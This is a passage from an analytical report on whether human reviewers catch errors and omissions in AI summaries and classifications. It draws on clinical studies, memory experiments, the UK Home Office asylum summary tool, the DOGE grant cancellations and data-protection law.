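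The experiments provide little evidence of how people behave when errors are as rare as they are in a good working system. In the trial in Pakistan, half of the recommendations in the flawed group had planted errors. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, and in Skitka's, the aid failed on 12 of 100 events. In the worked example from the start of this report, one accepted reading in 100 is wrong, so a clerk might check readings for an hour without coming across an error.

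If errors are rarer in practice than in the experiments, real checking could be worse than the results suggest, because a doctor who has just spotted one bad recommendation is likely to be wary of the next. Other differences could make real checking better. No patient suffered if a participant was careless, and most of the sessions were too short for people to learn where the machine tended to go wrong. A clerk who has handled a supplier's invoices for years may notice an odd total immediately. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than a model's own.

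The rates are therefore only a rough guide for an office deciding whether to have people check the 800 accepted readings. If its clerks accepted wrong readings as often as Lyell and colleagues' students obeyed false alerts, they would catch about three of the eight errors. At the rate Shaw and Nave's participants accepted wrong answers, they would catch one or two. If they also rejected correct readings as often as those participants rejected correct answers, they would reject about 55 of the 792. Clerks with the invoice in front of them should reject far fewer, because a second look would usually confirm a correct value. A second look would help them catch wrong readings only if something prompted them to take it.

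## Do readers of AI summaries notice what is wrong or missing?

Checking a summary takes much longer than checking an invoice total. Suppose a caseworker interviews a tenant for 50 minutes about damp in a flat, and a language model turns the 7,500-word transcript into 300 words. At an ordinary reading speed, the summary takes about a minute to read and the transcript half an hour. The summary might go wrong like this:

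| In the transcript | In the summary |
|---|---|
| "I think it started in March, but it might have been later" | The damp began in March |
| The tenant mentions in passing that her son has asthma | (nothing) |
| Nobody asks about earlier complaints | Earlier complaints: none |

The summary leaves out the tenant's doubt about the date, but it does include the date, so a reader might still question it. It omits the asthma entirely, so nothing in the summary would prompt a reader to ask about it. A confidence score can't flag the omission either, because there is no statement to score.

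The model wrote "Earlier complaints: none" because the template has a heading for every topic, which pushes the model to put something under each one. Kumar's Hunter prompt did the same with invoice fields. A landlord's lawyer would probably take the line to mean that the caseworker had asked about earlier complaints and the tenant had said there were none.

The caseworker can check the date by searching the transcript for "March". To be sure nothing is missing, though, they would have to read the whole transcript, and then the summary would save no time.

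### How doubt and tone disappear

Dutch and British researchers compared almost 5,000 AI summaries with the 200 abstracts and 100 full papers they summarised. Inside Higher Ed's *AI Research Summaries “Exaggerate Findings,” Study Warns* (2025) reports that the summaries tended to drop qualifiers and state results too broadly. One described a diabetes drug as an "effective and safe treatment" when the research had found it was "better than placebo".

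Summaries by older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 were about 2.6 times as likely as the original abstracts to generalise in this way. The figure was nine times for ChatGPT-4o and 39 times for Llama 3.3. (These are probably odds ratios, since a probability could be 39 times as high only if fewer than 3% of the abstracts generalised.) Telling the models to stay faithful to the source and avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the chance of an overgeneralised conclusion. Anthropic's Claude models wrote the most faithful summaries. All of these models are now old and current ones may do better, but an office should still test an instruction to be accurate before relying on it.

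Summaries can also change a text's tone. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, found that the summary's sentiment (positive, negative or neutral) differed from the source's in 26.4% of cases, averaged over the models they tested. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), nearly all the changes were to or from neutral. Sentiment switched between positive and negative in at most 4% of any model's summaries.

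Sentiment is also hard to score. One customer praised a tablet's price and apps, complained about its storage, and eventually returned it. A second language model, used for scoring, rated the review neutral and its summary negative. "Negative" seems fair for a review by someone who returned the product, though the summary left out that the customer enjoyed the tablet "most of the time".

In the same tests, telling a small Llama model not to omit any part of the text or alter its sentiment made almost no difference. The rate of changed sentiment went from 14.5% to 15.2% on product reviews and from 21.9% to 21.0% on news interviews.

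### Less editing, more errors

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors correct AI-drafted summaries. The study used 100 admissions to NYU Langone Health hospitals in New York. Each admission had two versions of the "hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay. The hospital's clinicians had written one, and a system built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the other.

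Ten residents (doctors in specialist training) edited the versions without being told who or what had written them. They had 10 minutes to read each patient's record and 3 minutes to improve each version. Eight senior doctors, who also didn't know the versions' origin, then compared the edited pairs, with two doctors judging each pair.

The residents changed 31.5% of the text in the AI drafts and 44.8% in the clinicians' versions. The senior doctors rated the edited AI drafts as more complete, and found no significant difference in overall quality. But they found more false statements in the AI drafts:

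| Which edited version was freer of false statements? | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| The clinicians' version | 52 (26%) |
| No difference | 129 (64.5%) |
| The AI version | 19 (9.5%) |

Of the 52 evaluations that favoured the clinicians' version, 43 favoured it only slightly. The senior doctors attributed many of the errors to awkward language and events in the wrong order.

The residents may have edited the AI drafts less because the drafts were better or because fluent writing hid the errors, and the amount of editing can't show which. Small and colleagues call their result the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried doctors to make more documentation errors than they do now. But the senior doctors saw only the edited versions. If the AI drafts began with twice as many false statements as the other drafts, the residents could have removed the same share from both sets and still left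 more in the AI versions. Counting errors before and after editing would have shown whether the residents removed a smaller share from the AI drafts.

Small and colleagues acknowledge that the three-minute limit may have inflated the errors. Their models couldn't process a whole record at once, so the system wrote summaries of summaries, which often scrambled the order of events. Newer models don't need this workaround. The researchers also didn't assess whether any of the errors could have harmed a patient.

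### Little harm reported at Stanford

In 2025, Stanford Health Care tried a newer system, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, that drafted hospital courses overnight. Doctors could use as much or as little of each draft as they liked. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that 11 senior hospital doctors took part over 10 weeks and that the time savings were modest.

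In a study that Grolleau and colleagues published in *JAMA Network Open* in May 2026, doctors used AI-generated text in 57% of the final notes for 384 discharges (epocrates, *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout*, 2026). They gave detailed safety feedback on 100 summaries and judged that 88 posed little or no risk of harm. Missing details were the main concern. Using the tool was also associated with lower burnout scores (Stanford University, 2026).

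These results are compatible with those from NYU because the two studies measured different things. At NYU, the senior doctors looked for any false statement and compared the AI drafts with the clinicians' versions. At Stanford, the doctors judged whether the drafts could cause harm if nobody edited them, and had no second version to compare them with. A draft can contain more errors than a doctor's own summary and still be harmless if the errors are minor, as most at NYU seem to have been. The newer model probably also made fewer errors.

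The two designs are also good at detecting different errors. Stanford's doctors had cared for the patients, so they could notice a missing fact that a stranger wouldn't know to look for. But their ratings could include only the problems they noticed. Suppose all 12 drafts they didn't clear had a harmful error, and that they caught three in five such drafts. Then 20 of the 100 drafts had a harmful error, including eight of the 88 they considered safe. This limitation matters most for missing details, which were the doctors' main concern and are the hardest errors to see.

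The senior doctors at NYU hadn't edited the drafts, so they could find errors that the editors had missed. But they had only 10 minutes with each record and would have overlooked some errors too. Two doctors who judged the same pair also gave exactly the same rating less than half the time on each measure of quality.

The Stanford feedback covered only about a quarter of the discharges. If doctors were more willing to comment on drafts they had found useful, the ratings would look too favourable. A sample of 100 drafts is also too small to rule out rare but serious mistakes. Even if none had contained a life-threatening error, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

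The lower burnout scores are encouraging, but the pilot had no group of doctors working without the tool over the same period, so the scores may have improved because something else changed on the ward or because the doctors enjoyed trying something new. Even if the tool did reduce burnout, the drafts could still contain errors. A doctor who finds a draft helpful and signs it quickly will feel less burdened, whether or not it left something out.

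### An edited draft may not be a checked one

Researchers can measure what reviewers miss by planting errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) did this in a simulation, with no real patients, in which primary-care doctors used AI drafts to answer messages. Some doctors sent drafts with the planted errors still in them.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In live pilots, few clinicians used the drafts, and those who did nearly always had to edit them before sending. Many felt the drafts reduced their burden, but measurements of time saved were inconsistent.

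A doctor can shorten a reply and soften its tone without noticing that it recommends the wrong test, so all this editing doesn't prove that doctors are checking the drafts. Edits to style also make the usual measures look reassuring, because those measures count changed characters, and correcting a dose from 50 mg to 5 mg changes only one. A hospital would learn more by counting the edits that corrected a fact and having someone compare a sample of the sent messages with the patients' records.

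### When the summary changes what people remember

A study published in September 2026 by Sim, Eiger and Kohno casts doubt on the idea that the best reviewer of a summary is someone who was there, like the caseworker who interviewed the tenant or the doctor who treated the patient. The study, *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, adapts a well-known 1978 experiment in which the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues found that misleading information can change what people remember of an accident.

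According to *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (SmarterArticles, 2026), participants watched a 25-second animation in which a red car approached a junction and hit a pedestrian. The junction had a stop sign in one version and a yield (give way) sign in the other. A day or two later, participants read a summary that named either the right sign or the wrong one, then answered 12 questions about the video.

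Of those who had read the accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who had read the misleading one. Guessing between the two possible answers would be right about 50% of the time. Nearly everyone (96.6%) could still say whether it had been day or night.

Careless reading doesn't explain the result. Centrum.cz's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů* reports that the summary appeared one sentence at a time, with a pause before readers could continue. Accuracy among the misled readers was similar whether they believed the author was an AI (46.3%) or a person (43.4%), according to TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge*.

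Every participant read one summary or the other, so the 39-point gap may include people whom the accurate summary reminded of a sign they had forgotten, as well as people whom the wrong summary misled. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 39% of people gave whichever answer was in their summary. Some of them may have had a correct memory that the summary replaced, while others may never have noticed the sign. Either way, the wrong sign would look right to them if they had to approve a report.

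The researchers had also put the wrong sign into the summary themselves. To find out what errors AI systems make unaided, they had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produce 20 summaries of the two clips. All 20 contained errors, and on average they left out 51.6% of the central details. Nineteen left out that the car hit the pedestrian. Eiger worries in The National's *AI-generated summaries can manipulate memories, study says* (2026) that police departments may be using video summaries without rigorous testing.

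These error rates come from one prompt and two very similar animations. The models may have been bad at interpreting video rather than at deciding what to include, so the rates are a poor guide to how well a model would summarise a transcript. The memory test involved a wrong detail, not a missing one, so it can't show whether people become less likely to remember the collision after reading a summary that leaves it out.

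An earlier experiment with 180 people found a weaker effect, according to PsyPost. Those who read a misleading AI summary had only slightly more false memories than those who read an honest summary or none, and the difference could have been due to chance. People who talked to a misleading chatbot had the most false memories. Because the participants were divided among several groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of the summaries.

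A third experiment supports Sim and colleagues. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, gave 432 people an accurate account of a domestic-violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated police report. According to their conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), errors in the report distorted people's memory and perceptions of the incident. Having people actively review the report partly protected them.

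If the effect carries over to offices and hospitals, reviewers who have read the draft can't use their memory as an independent check on it. A caseworker who hears a tenant say "it might have been later" on Monday and reads "the damp began in March" in the draft on Wednesday may remember the tenant saying March. The risk probably grows with the delay and with the number of similar interviews in between.

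### Readers who don't think they were influenced

Most people who read a summary know only what it tells them about the original. In Alessa and colleagues' second experiment, 70 people read either product reviews or AI summaries of them and said whether they would buy the product. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that participants said they would buy in 83.7% of cases after positive AI summaries and 52.3% after the original reviews. The paper's abstract describes this as "32% more likely", but that is the gap in percentage points, and the relative increase is 60%.

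The effect is large, but the experiment used positive summaries, so it doesn't show what a typical summary does. In the tests on older models, the most common change in product reviews was from positive to neutral, which would presumably make people less keen to buy. The sample was also small, and nobody spent any money. Still, the participants evidently didn't make up for whatever the summaries had left out of the reviews.

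Readers may also be wrong about how much a summary has influenced them. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants made decisions with both AI summaries and user reviews available. They ranked the summaries below the reviews, and said they sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. But the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it that way, and it often influenced people who had marked it as unhelpful.

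Warning sceptical readers not to trust AI may achieve little, because they already distrust it. Their distrust also means that an organisation can't find out how much its staff rely on summaries by asking them. It would be more reliable to give some staff the summary and others the full document, and compare their decisions.

### Headings, source links and marked doubt

Nobody in these experiments saw the same facts in two layouts, so it is still an inference that uniform headings make a summary seem complete. The NYU results are at most suggestive. The senior doctors rated the AI drafts more complete because the drafts more consistently described how the patient arrived, how the hospital treated them and how the problem resolved. A summary can cover all three and still omit an important fact about one of them, but the senior doctors had read the record and may have noticed some of these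 gaps.

A simple, direct test would be to remove the same fact from two summaries, one in continuous prose and one under headings, and count how many readers of each notice. Researchers could also replace "none" with "not discussed" where the source doesn't cover a topic, and see whether readers ask more questions. If they do, the change would be worth making everywhere because it takes one extra line in the prompt, though the model would still have to distinguish an answer of "no" from a question that nobody asked.

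Source links should make false statements easier to catch. After their study, Small and colleagues worked with the software's maker to link each fact in a draft to the clinical notes, so that doctors can check it quickly. If the tenant's summary contains 20 statements and each link takes 15 seconds to follow, the caseworker can check them all in five minutes instead of half an hour. But the links have to be correct, and people have to use them. In the ExtractBench tests, even the best system found the exact words less than half the time, and Lyell and colleagues' students obeyed most false alerts despite having a drug reference available.

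Links can't reveal omissions directly, because a missing fact has no link. But a reviewer could mark the passages of the transcript that no statement links to. Most would be greetings and repetition, but they would include the sentence about asthma. The caseworker could skim them in a few minutes, which a normal summary doesn't allow.

Keeping the source's own doubt is easier still. Writing "began in March or possibly later" adds three words and shows the reader that there is something to ask the tenant. It also stops a later system from extracting "March" as a firm date. Doubt that comes from the model needs different wording, such as "March (recording unclear)", so that the reader knows to replay the recording instead.

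### What people would read instead

All of this is a weaker argument against AI summaries when people wouldn't otherwise read the source carefully, and often they wouldn't. An official deciding an asylum claim may have a duty to read the whole interview, but a doctor with 20 new patients and half an hour's reading for each would need 10 hours. In practice the doctor skims the records, reads a colleague's summary or goes without. A doctor who skims also misses things, and nobody can check afterwards what they were.

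Summaries written by people also have flaws. At NYU, the residents changed nearly half of the text clinicians had written, and in 19 of the 200 evaluations, the edited AI draft had fewer false statements of the two versions. Small and colleagues describe doctors' summaries of hospital stays as increasingly long, redundant and inaccurate, partly because busy staff copy passages from earlier notes without editing them.

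*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared the two kinds of summary for 100 hospital stays in San Francisco. JUCM reports no significant difference in overall quality. The AI versions were more concise and coherent but less comprehensive. The NYU study found the opposite on completeness, but it used a different system and different patients, and residents had edited both versions first. Whether AI summaries omit more than doctors' probably depends on the system and the editing.

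AI drafts can save considerable time, since a discharge summary takes 15 to 30 minutes to write, according to Stanford University. If a draft saves 10 minutes and the doctor spends five of them checking the record for anything missing, the summary may be better than one a tired doctor would have written from scratch. If the doctor spends all 10 minutes on other work, the hospital has replaced the doctor's errors with the draft's, and should at least find out which are worse.

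A summary can do harm even if it is only used to decide what to read. A housing office might use summaries to find the transcripts that mention a child's health, then have a caseworker read those in full. If a tenant said her son has asthma and the summary left it out, nobody would read her transcript. The office could estimate how often this happens by reading a random sample of the transcripts it didn't select. Reading 40 would take 20 hours, and if one in ten of their summaries left out something about a child's health, the reader should find about four.

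## What happens when officials decide from AI readings of documents?

Caseworkers at the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, decide whether people who seek asylum may stay in the country. They work partly from interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Since April 2026, a language model has summarised these transcripts for them.

A caseworker has to consider every material fact when deciding whether someone has a well-founded fear of persecution. One sentence about an arrest can settle a claim, so a summary that leaves it out could contribute to sending someone back to danger.

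### A pilot without the worst summaries

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week trials of the summary tool in 2024. Sixty caseworkers used it in the first and 45 in the second, while 15 worked without it each time. Caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%, so a review must have taken them about 49 minutes instead of 72.

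Technical specialists checked every summary before these caseworkers saw it, and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or had information missing. The affected claims went ahead as usual, without a summary.

The screening protected applicants, but it means the pilot tested the tool and a specialist together. Without the specialist, a caseworker with 100 claims would get about nine faulty summaries without knowing which ones. Because the screening removed these summaries, the pilot can't show how many the caseworker would notice or how they would affect decisions. Caseworkers who see only good summaries may also learn to trust the tool more than they should, like the radiologists in the earlier mammogram study, who were shown ten correct suggestions first.

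The 23-minute saving also leaves out the specialists' time. To find a missing fact, a specialist has to read the transcript, which took caseworkers without the tool about 72 minutes. The office saves time overall only if the specialist finishes in less than 23 minutes. To get the full saving, the office would have to stop screening every summary, and it would then be using a different process from the one it tested.

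The summaries also gave no references to the transcript. The designers left them out to keep the pilot technically simple. Some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result, presumably because they had to search for each passage themselves.

The Home Office used interviews, including 11 after the second trial, to assess whether caseworkers relied too much on the summaries. None of the interviewees felt that the summary had influenced their decisions, or that it could. But people often misjudge this, as the research on summaries in the last section found. The caseworkers also said that the summary oriented them to the basis of the claim, which probably affected what they looked for next.

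Reviewers checked a sample of decisions and found that a similar proportion passed with and without the tool. They attributed none of the failures to the tool. This is mildly reassuring, but the trials recorded only 334 cases with summaries and 95 without. Even if the reviewers had checked every case, a ten-percentage-point gap could have been due to chance if about half of the decisions passed.

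The survey was even smaller, with 26 caseworkers replying after the first trial and only six after the second, so the evaluation excluded the second set of replies. About 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. Critics often quote the finding that 23% of users weren't fully confident in the summaries, which would be six people if the figure comes from this survey.

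The evaluation acknowledges most of these limits. It says the pilots were small and the offices weren't chosen to be representative. It recommends fixing the tool's known limitations before a full roll-out and monitoring its accuracy afterwards.

### After the roll-out

In April 2026 a member of Parliament asked about the error rates of AI tools in asylum work. The minister's written answer, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), gave figures from the pilot of one such tool, which became operational a week later, on 27 April.

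Most of what is known about the tool's accuracy since then comes from Open Rights Group, which campaigns for the government to ban AI in immigration decisions. The group's evidence consists largely of ministers' answers and replies to freedom-of-information requests. In October, its *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reported that Home Office specialists had checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July, and had found a higher error rate than in the pilot.

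The 0.3% figure is rough because it compares the 203 summaries that specialists checked with an estimated total. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* explains that this total is an estimate of 70,000 cases processed in the period. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, gets the same total by multiplying an average of 17,515 cases a month by four. But the tool was in use for only about three of those months, and some cases may not have produced a summary. If there were 20,000 summaries, the specialists checked 1%. On either estimate, nearly all the summaries reached caseworkers without the screening used in the pilot.

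Illingworth also gives the counts behind the error rate, from the Home Office's reply to a freedom-of-information request. Of the 203 summaries, 139 passed and 45 failed, which agrees with the 22% in Open Rights Group's report. The other 19 were presumably flagged as doubtful. Failed and flagged summaries go to a second review, and of the 56 that were reviewed again, 30 failed.

| | Pilot, 2024 | April to July 2026 |
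|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All | 203 |
| Found unfit | 9% | 22% at first review, 15% at second |
| Grounds for failing | Inaccurate, or information missing | Not useful for orientation in the case, or a low score for factual consistency |

The 15% is 30 out of 203. It may be slightly too low, because only 56 of the 64 summaries that needed a second review (45 failures and 19 flagged) had one. If the specialists chose the summaries at random, chance could also move the figure about five points either way. The rise from 9% to 15% is therefore less certain than the rise to 22%.

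The two periods also used different tests. A summary can now fail for being unhelpful, even if everything in it is true. Illingworth reports that specialists score whether a summary left out the most important facts, but a bad score for omissions can't by itself make the summary fail. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. The new figures may therefore miss some of the most dangerous faults, though a reviewer might call a summary useless for orientation because of what it omitted.

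Open Rights Group says the tool runs on GPT-4o, now an old model. A newer model would probably make fewer errors, but the office would have to test it on asylum interviews to know how many it makes.

Caseworkers can report bad summaries to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If 15% of summaries were unfit, even 10,000 summaries would have included 1,500 to report. As Illingworth points out, voluntary reporting always misses a lot, and a busy caseworker may notice a poor summary, read the transcript instead and tell nobody. The number of reports doesn't measure how many errors caseworkers catch, and the inbox can't replace checking a sample of summaries.

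Open Rights Group also questions whether the tool has made the system faster. It found that there had been about 42% fewer initial decisions a month since April than a year earlier, and that the average time from interview to decision was 29% longer. Staffing, the mix of claims and other policies could explain both changes, so they don't show that the tool slowed decisions. But a saving of 23 minutes matters little to an applicant who waits months, unless it lets the office decide more claims.

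### "An aid to case working"

The government replies that people decide the claims and the tool only assists them. Norris called it "an aid to case working" and said that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide. They can't decide a claim from the tool alone, and quality checks cover whether they considered every document.

This reply has some merit, because many caseworkers conducted the interview themselves, so the summary reminds them of a conversation they took part in. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), a report by the independent inspector of borders and immigration, includes a survey in which 73% of decision makers said they always or often use the "interview-decide" model, where the same person conducts the interview and decides the claim. Someone who knows the outline of a case can also read a transcript faster without skipping any of it.

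But the 23 minutes were saved on reviewing transcripts. A good outline can speed up careful reading, so Illingworth goes slightly too far in arguing that the saving exists only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. Still, when reading time falls by a third, some people are probably reading less closely, and the evaluation didn't measure how much of each transcript they read.

The rule requires caseworkers to read everything, but not to look for errors in the summary. In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing from Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London, Alsherif and Deen (2026) object that caseworkers have no duty to verify the output against its source. They argue that having a person sign the decision can't fix this, because the tool has already shaped what that person sees. A caseworker who reads the summary first may search the transcript for the claim it describes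 and pay less attention to a threat it left out.

The quality checks offer little protection. According to Tuckett, the target is to sample 2% of decisions, and Illingworth reports that the mandatory check doesn't cover the summary. A decision can pass a check on whether the official considered the transcript even if the official relied on the summary for the decisive fact.

Tuckett's inspection also found conditions that make careful checking unlikely. Of 252 decision makers, 84% said that senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work, and 2% said quality. Managers raised productivity targets in July 2025, when none of the main decision-making units was meeting its quality target. In the year to May 2025, 42% of decision makers left, typically after about 11 months in the job. As they leave, some claims presumably pass to people who weren't at the interview, so the summary can't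 remind them of what was said.

Inspectors found that staff had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. Copilot was not permitted for this work. Managers said they had dealt with these cases, but rules about the proper role of AI evidently need to be enforced.

The inspection ended before the roll-out, and only six of those surveyed had used the summary tool, so it can't measure the tool's effect on decisions. Without it, decisions were often poor. In the year to October 2025, inspectors calculated that only 54% of sampled decisions were satisfactory, while the Home Office calculated 62%. Assessors thought most of the others probably had the correct outcome, but 6% of the total were probably wrong. Inspectors found that caseworkers had explored important facts inadequately and assessed them poorly. A reliable summary could help an inexperienced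 caseworker do both better. To find out whether this tool does, the Home Office would have to compare decisions made with its unscreened summaries and without them.

Applicants are in the best position to notice an omission, because they know what they said. But the Home Office doesn't tell them that it has used AI on their claim, and although they can correct the record of the interview, they can't see the AI summary. Showing it to them would take time, and many would need a translation. But the summary would then get a second reader with a strong reason to look for mistakes, which it doesn't have now.

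The Home Office is right about who formally decides, but the evidence gives little reason to think those officials reliably catch errors in the summaries.

### A one-line prompt and 1,400 grants

US officials used an AI model to classify documents, then relied on the results to withdraw money from scholars. In early April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds research and public projects. In May 2026 a federal court ruled the cancellations unlawful.

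Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, describes the method. Two staff members from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body set up to cut spending, fed hundreds of grant descriptions into ChatGPT. They asked of each, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion, which the president had ordered agencies to stop funding.)

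The question was vague, and "at all" made it as broad as possible. A former DOGE employee testified that he hadn't defined DEI in the prompt and didn't know how ChatGPT understood the term, according to the Miami Herald. The model flagged a whaling museum that wanted to create "an inclusive and impactful experience". It flagged a film about the Colfax Massacre, in which a white mob killed Black Americans in 1873, because the event had affected Black civil rights. It gave only "#DEI" as its explanation for flagging a study of how the plastics industry influenced city policy.

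An official who opened the application for the plastics study could have seen within minutes that this was not an explanation. Ascher writes that DOGE instead adopted the outputs wholesale. The Miami Herald's account differs slightly. It mentions a spreadsheet that combined the outputs with recommendations from the agency's staff, so ChatGPT may not have been the only source for every cancellation.

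The government argued that the exchange with ChatGPT had only provided context and hadn't tainted the final decisions. The court understood this as an attempt to blame the chatbot and rejected it. In passages Ascher quotes, the court found that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, defined the criterion, and then adopted ChatGPT's classifications and reasons to justify the cancellations. It concluded that "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes", and refused to treat the model as an "independent, intervening actor".

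In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2026) found that the cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to choose which grants to end. The result would have been the same even if the model had identified DEI perfectly, because the government wasn't allowed to choose grants on that basis. The case is therefore strong evidence that an office is responsible for a reason it adopts, even if a model wrote it, but only weak evidence about how courts would treat an honest misreading.

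The judgment also describes how the agency normally awards grants. Panels of experts review each proposal, staff make recommendations, a council considers them, and the chair makes the final decision. The acting chair testified that chairs accept the council's recommendation more than 90% of the time because they trust the earlier review. That rate is reasonable when several informed people have already examined the proposal, but quick approval adds very little when the only earlier reader is a chatbot with a one-line prompt.

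Both governments had to explain what the AI contributed, although the American ruling has no force in Britain and the asylum tool doesn't recommend a decision. An office that relies on a summary for its facts should probably be no freer to disown the summary's errors than DOGE was to disown ChatGPT's reasons.

### What the law asks of the human

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises.

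Under guidelines that EU data protection regulators adopted in 2018, an office can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee give every output token approval. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding on a loan. So even if a bank employee signs the refusal, the decision may have been made earlier, when the score was calculated. A yes-or-no label for each grant is similar to such a score, while an interview summary is less so because it contains no recommendation.

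Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. These took effect in February 2026, before the summary tool's roll-out. They treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

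The UK law is usually looser than the old one. It lets organisations make many significant decisions by machine alone, as long as they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the result and get a human to intervene. The restrictions are tighter for sensitive data, such as religion, health, political opinions and sexual orientation. Asylum claims are full of such data, so whether a caseworker's involvement counts as meaningful matters a great deal.

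A caseworker who interviews someone, weighs the evidence and writes reasons is probably meaningfully involved in the decision, because that is much more than approving an output. But the test measures how involved the person was, and a caseworker who thinks hard about a summary that omits the crucial fact is still misinformed. The rule on automated decisions was written for machines that decide, so it is a rather poor fit for machines that select the evidence.

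Other rules may fit better. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group, stressed in March 2026 that the asylum tools write new text instead of indexing existing text, so they may leave out crucial information. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's account of the opinion, a decision based on a bad summary might then be unlawful because the official ignored material evidence or made a material error of fact. An applicant could make either argument without showing that the machine decided anything. But they would first have to discover the mistake, which is difficult if they don't know the summary exists.

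The EU's AI Act deals more directly with how people use a machine's output. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. A separate article requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

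The Act lists systems that help authorities examine asylum applications as high-risk. The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's "digital omnibus" amendments postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. They don't bind the Home Office, since Britain is outside the EU. An EU country with a similar tool might argue that it only performs a preparatory task, which the Act exempts if the system poses no significant risk and does no profiling. That would raise the same dispute as in Britain, though in different legal terms, over whether a summary that a caseworker reads before deciding is merely preparatory.

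Another weakness of Article 14 is that awareness of automation bias doesn't prevent it. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had taken a course on language models and still did much worse when given flawed advice. A provider could satisfy much of the article's wording with a clear warning and an override button, while overseers still accepted most of the errors.

### What a signature can't prove

A signature shows who took responsibility for a decision, but not what they read or whether they could have changed the result. An official who approves 200 recommendations in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. That may be enough time to check an invoice total against the page, but not to read a 50-page transcript, so a court would have good reason to doubt that the official considered all the relevant data.

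How often officials override the machine isn't proof either, as the earlier example of three clerks with the same acceptance rate showed. Better evidence would be that the official had the source document and enough time to use it, was allowed to disagree without missing a target, and recorded reasons beyond the machine's own. The asylum caseworkers have the document and are allowed to disagree. Tuckett's findings cast doubt on whether they have enough time, and the lack of references to the transcript means they need more.

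An official who signs a decision based on an AI reading can be blamed if the reading is wrong. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame because they were the last person to touch the system, even if they had little control over what it did. This protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

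One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Many people blamed the operators, who had failed to realise that a valve was stuck open. But the light on their control panel showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, not that it had closed. Similarly, a summary that says "Earlier complaints: none" can mislead a caseworker when nobody asked about earlier complaints.

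If an asylum refusal is wrong because the summary left out an arrest, the file will show that a caseworker decided the claim and was supposed to read everything. It's less likely to show who wrote the prompt, who left out the references or who set the targets. The statement that "caseworkers decide" is meant to reassure the public, but it also assigns blame for such mistakes to caseworkers in advance.

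A good reply to Elish is that somebody has to answer for a decision. If officials could excuse an error by pointing to the software, applicants would be worse off. In law, applicants also challenge the Home Office rather than the individual caseworker. Some people who use AI do have real control. The DOGE staff, for example, chose the tool and wrote the question, but the government tried to shift the blame to the model.

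Both cases are consistent with the idea that people should be responsible for what they control. The American court applied something like this idea when it listed who had selected the tool, written the prompt and defined the criterion. By the same reasoning, a caseworker should be responsible for ignoring a fact that was plainly in front of them, but the Home Office should be responsible if its summary left the fact out and its deadlines gave the caseworker little chance to find it.

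## How can human review be made to catch errors?

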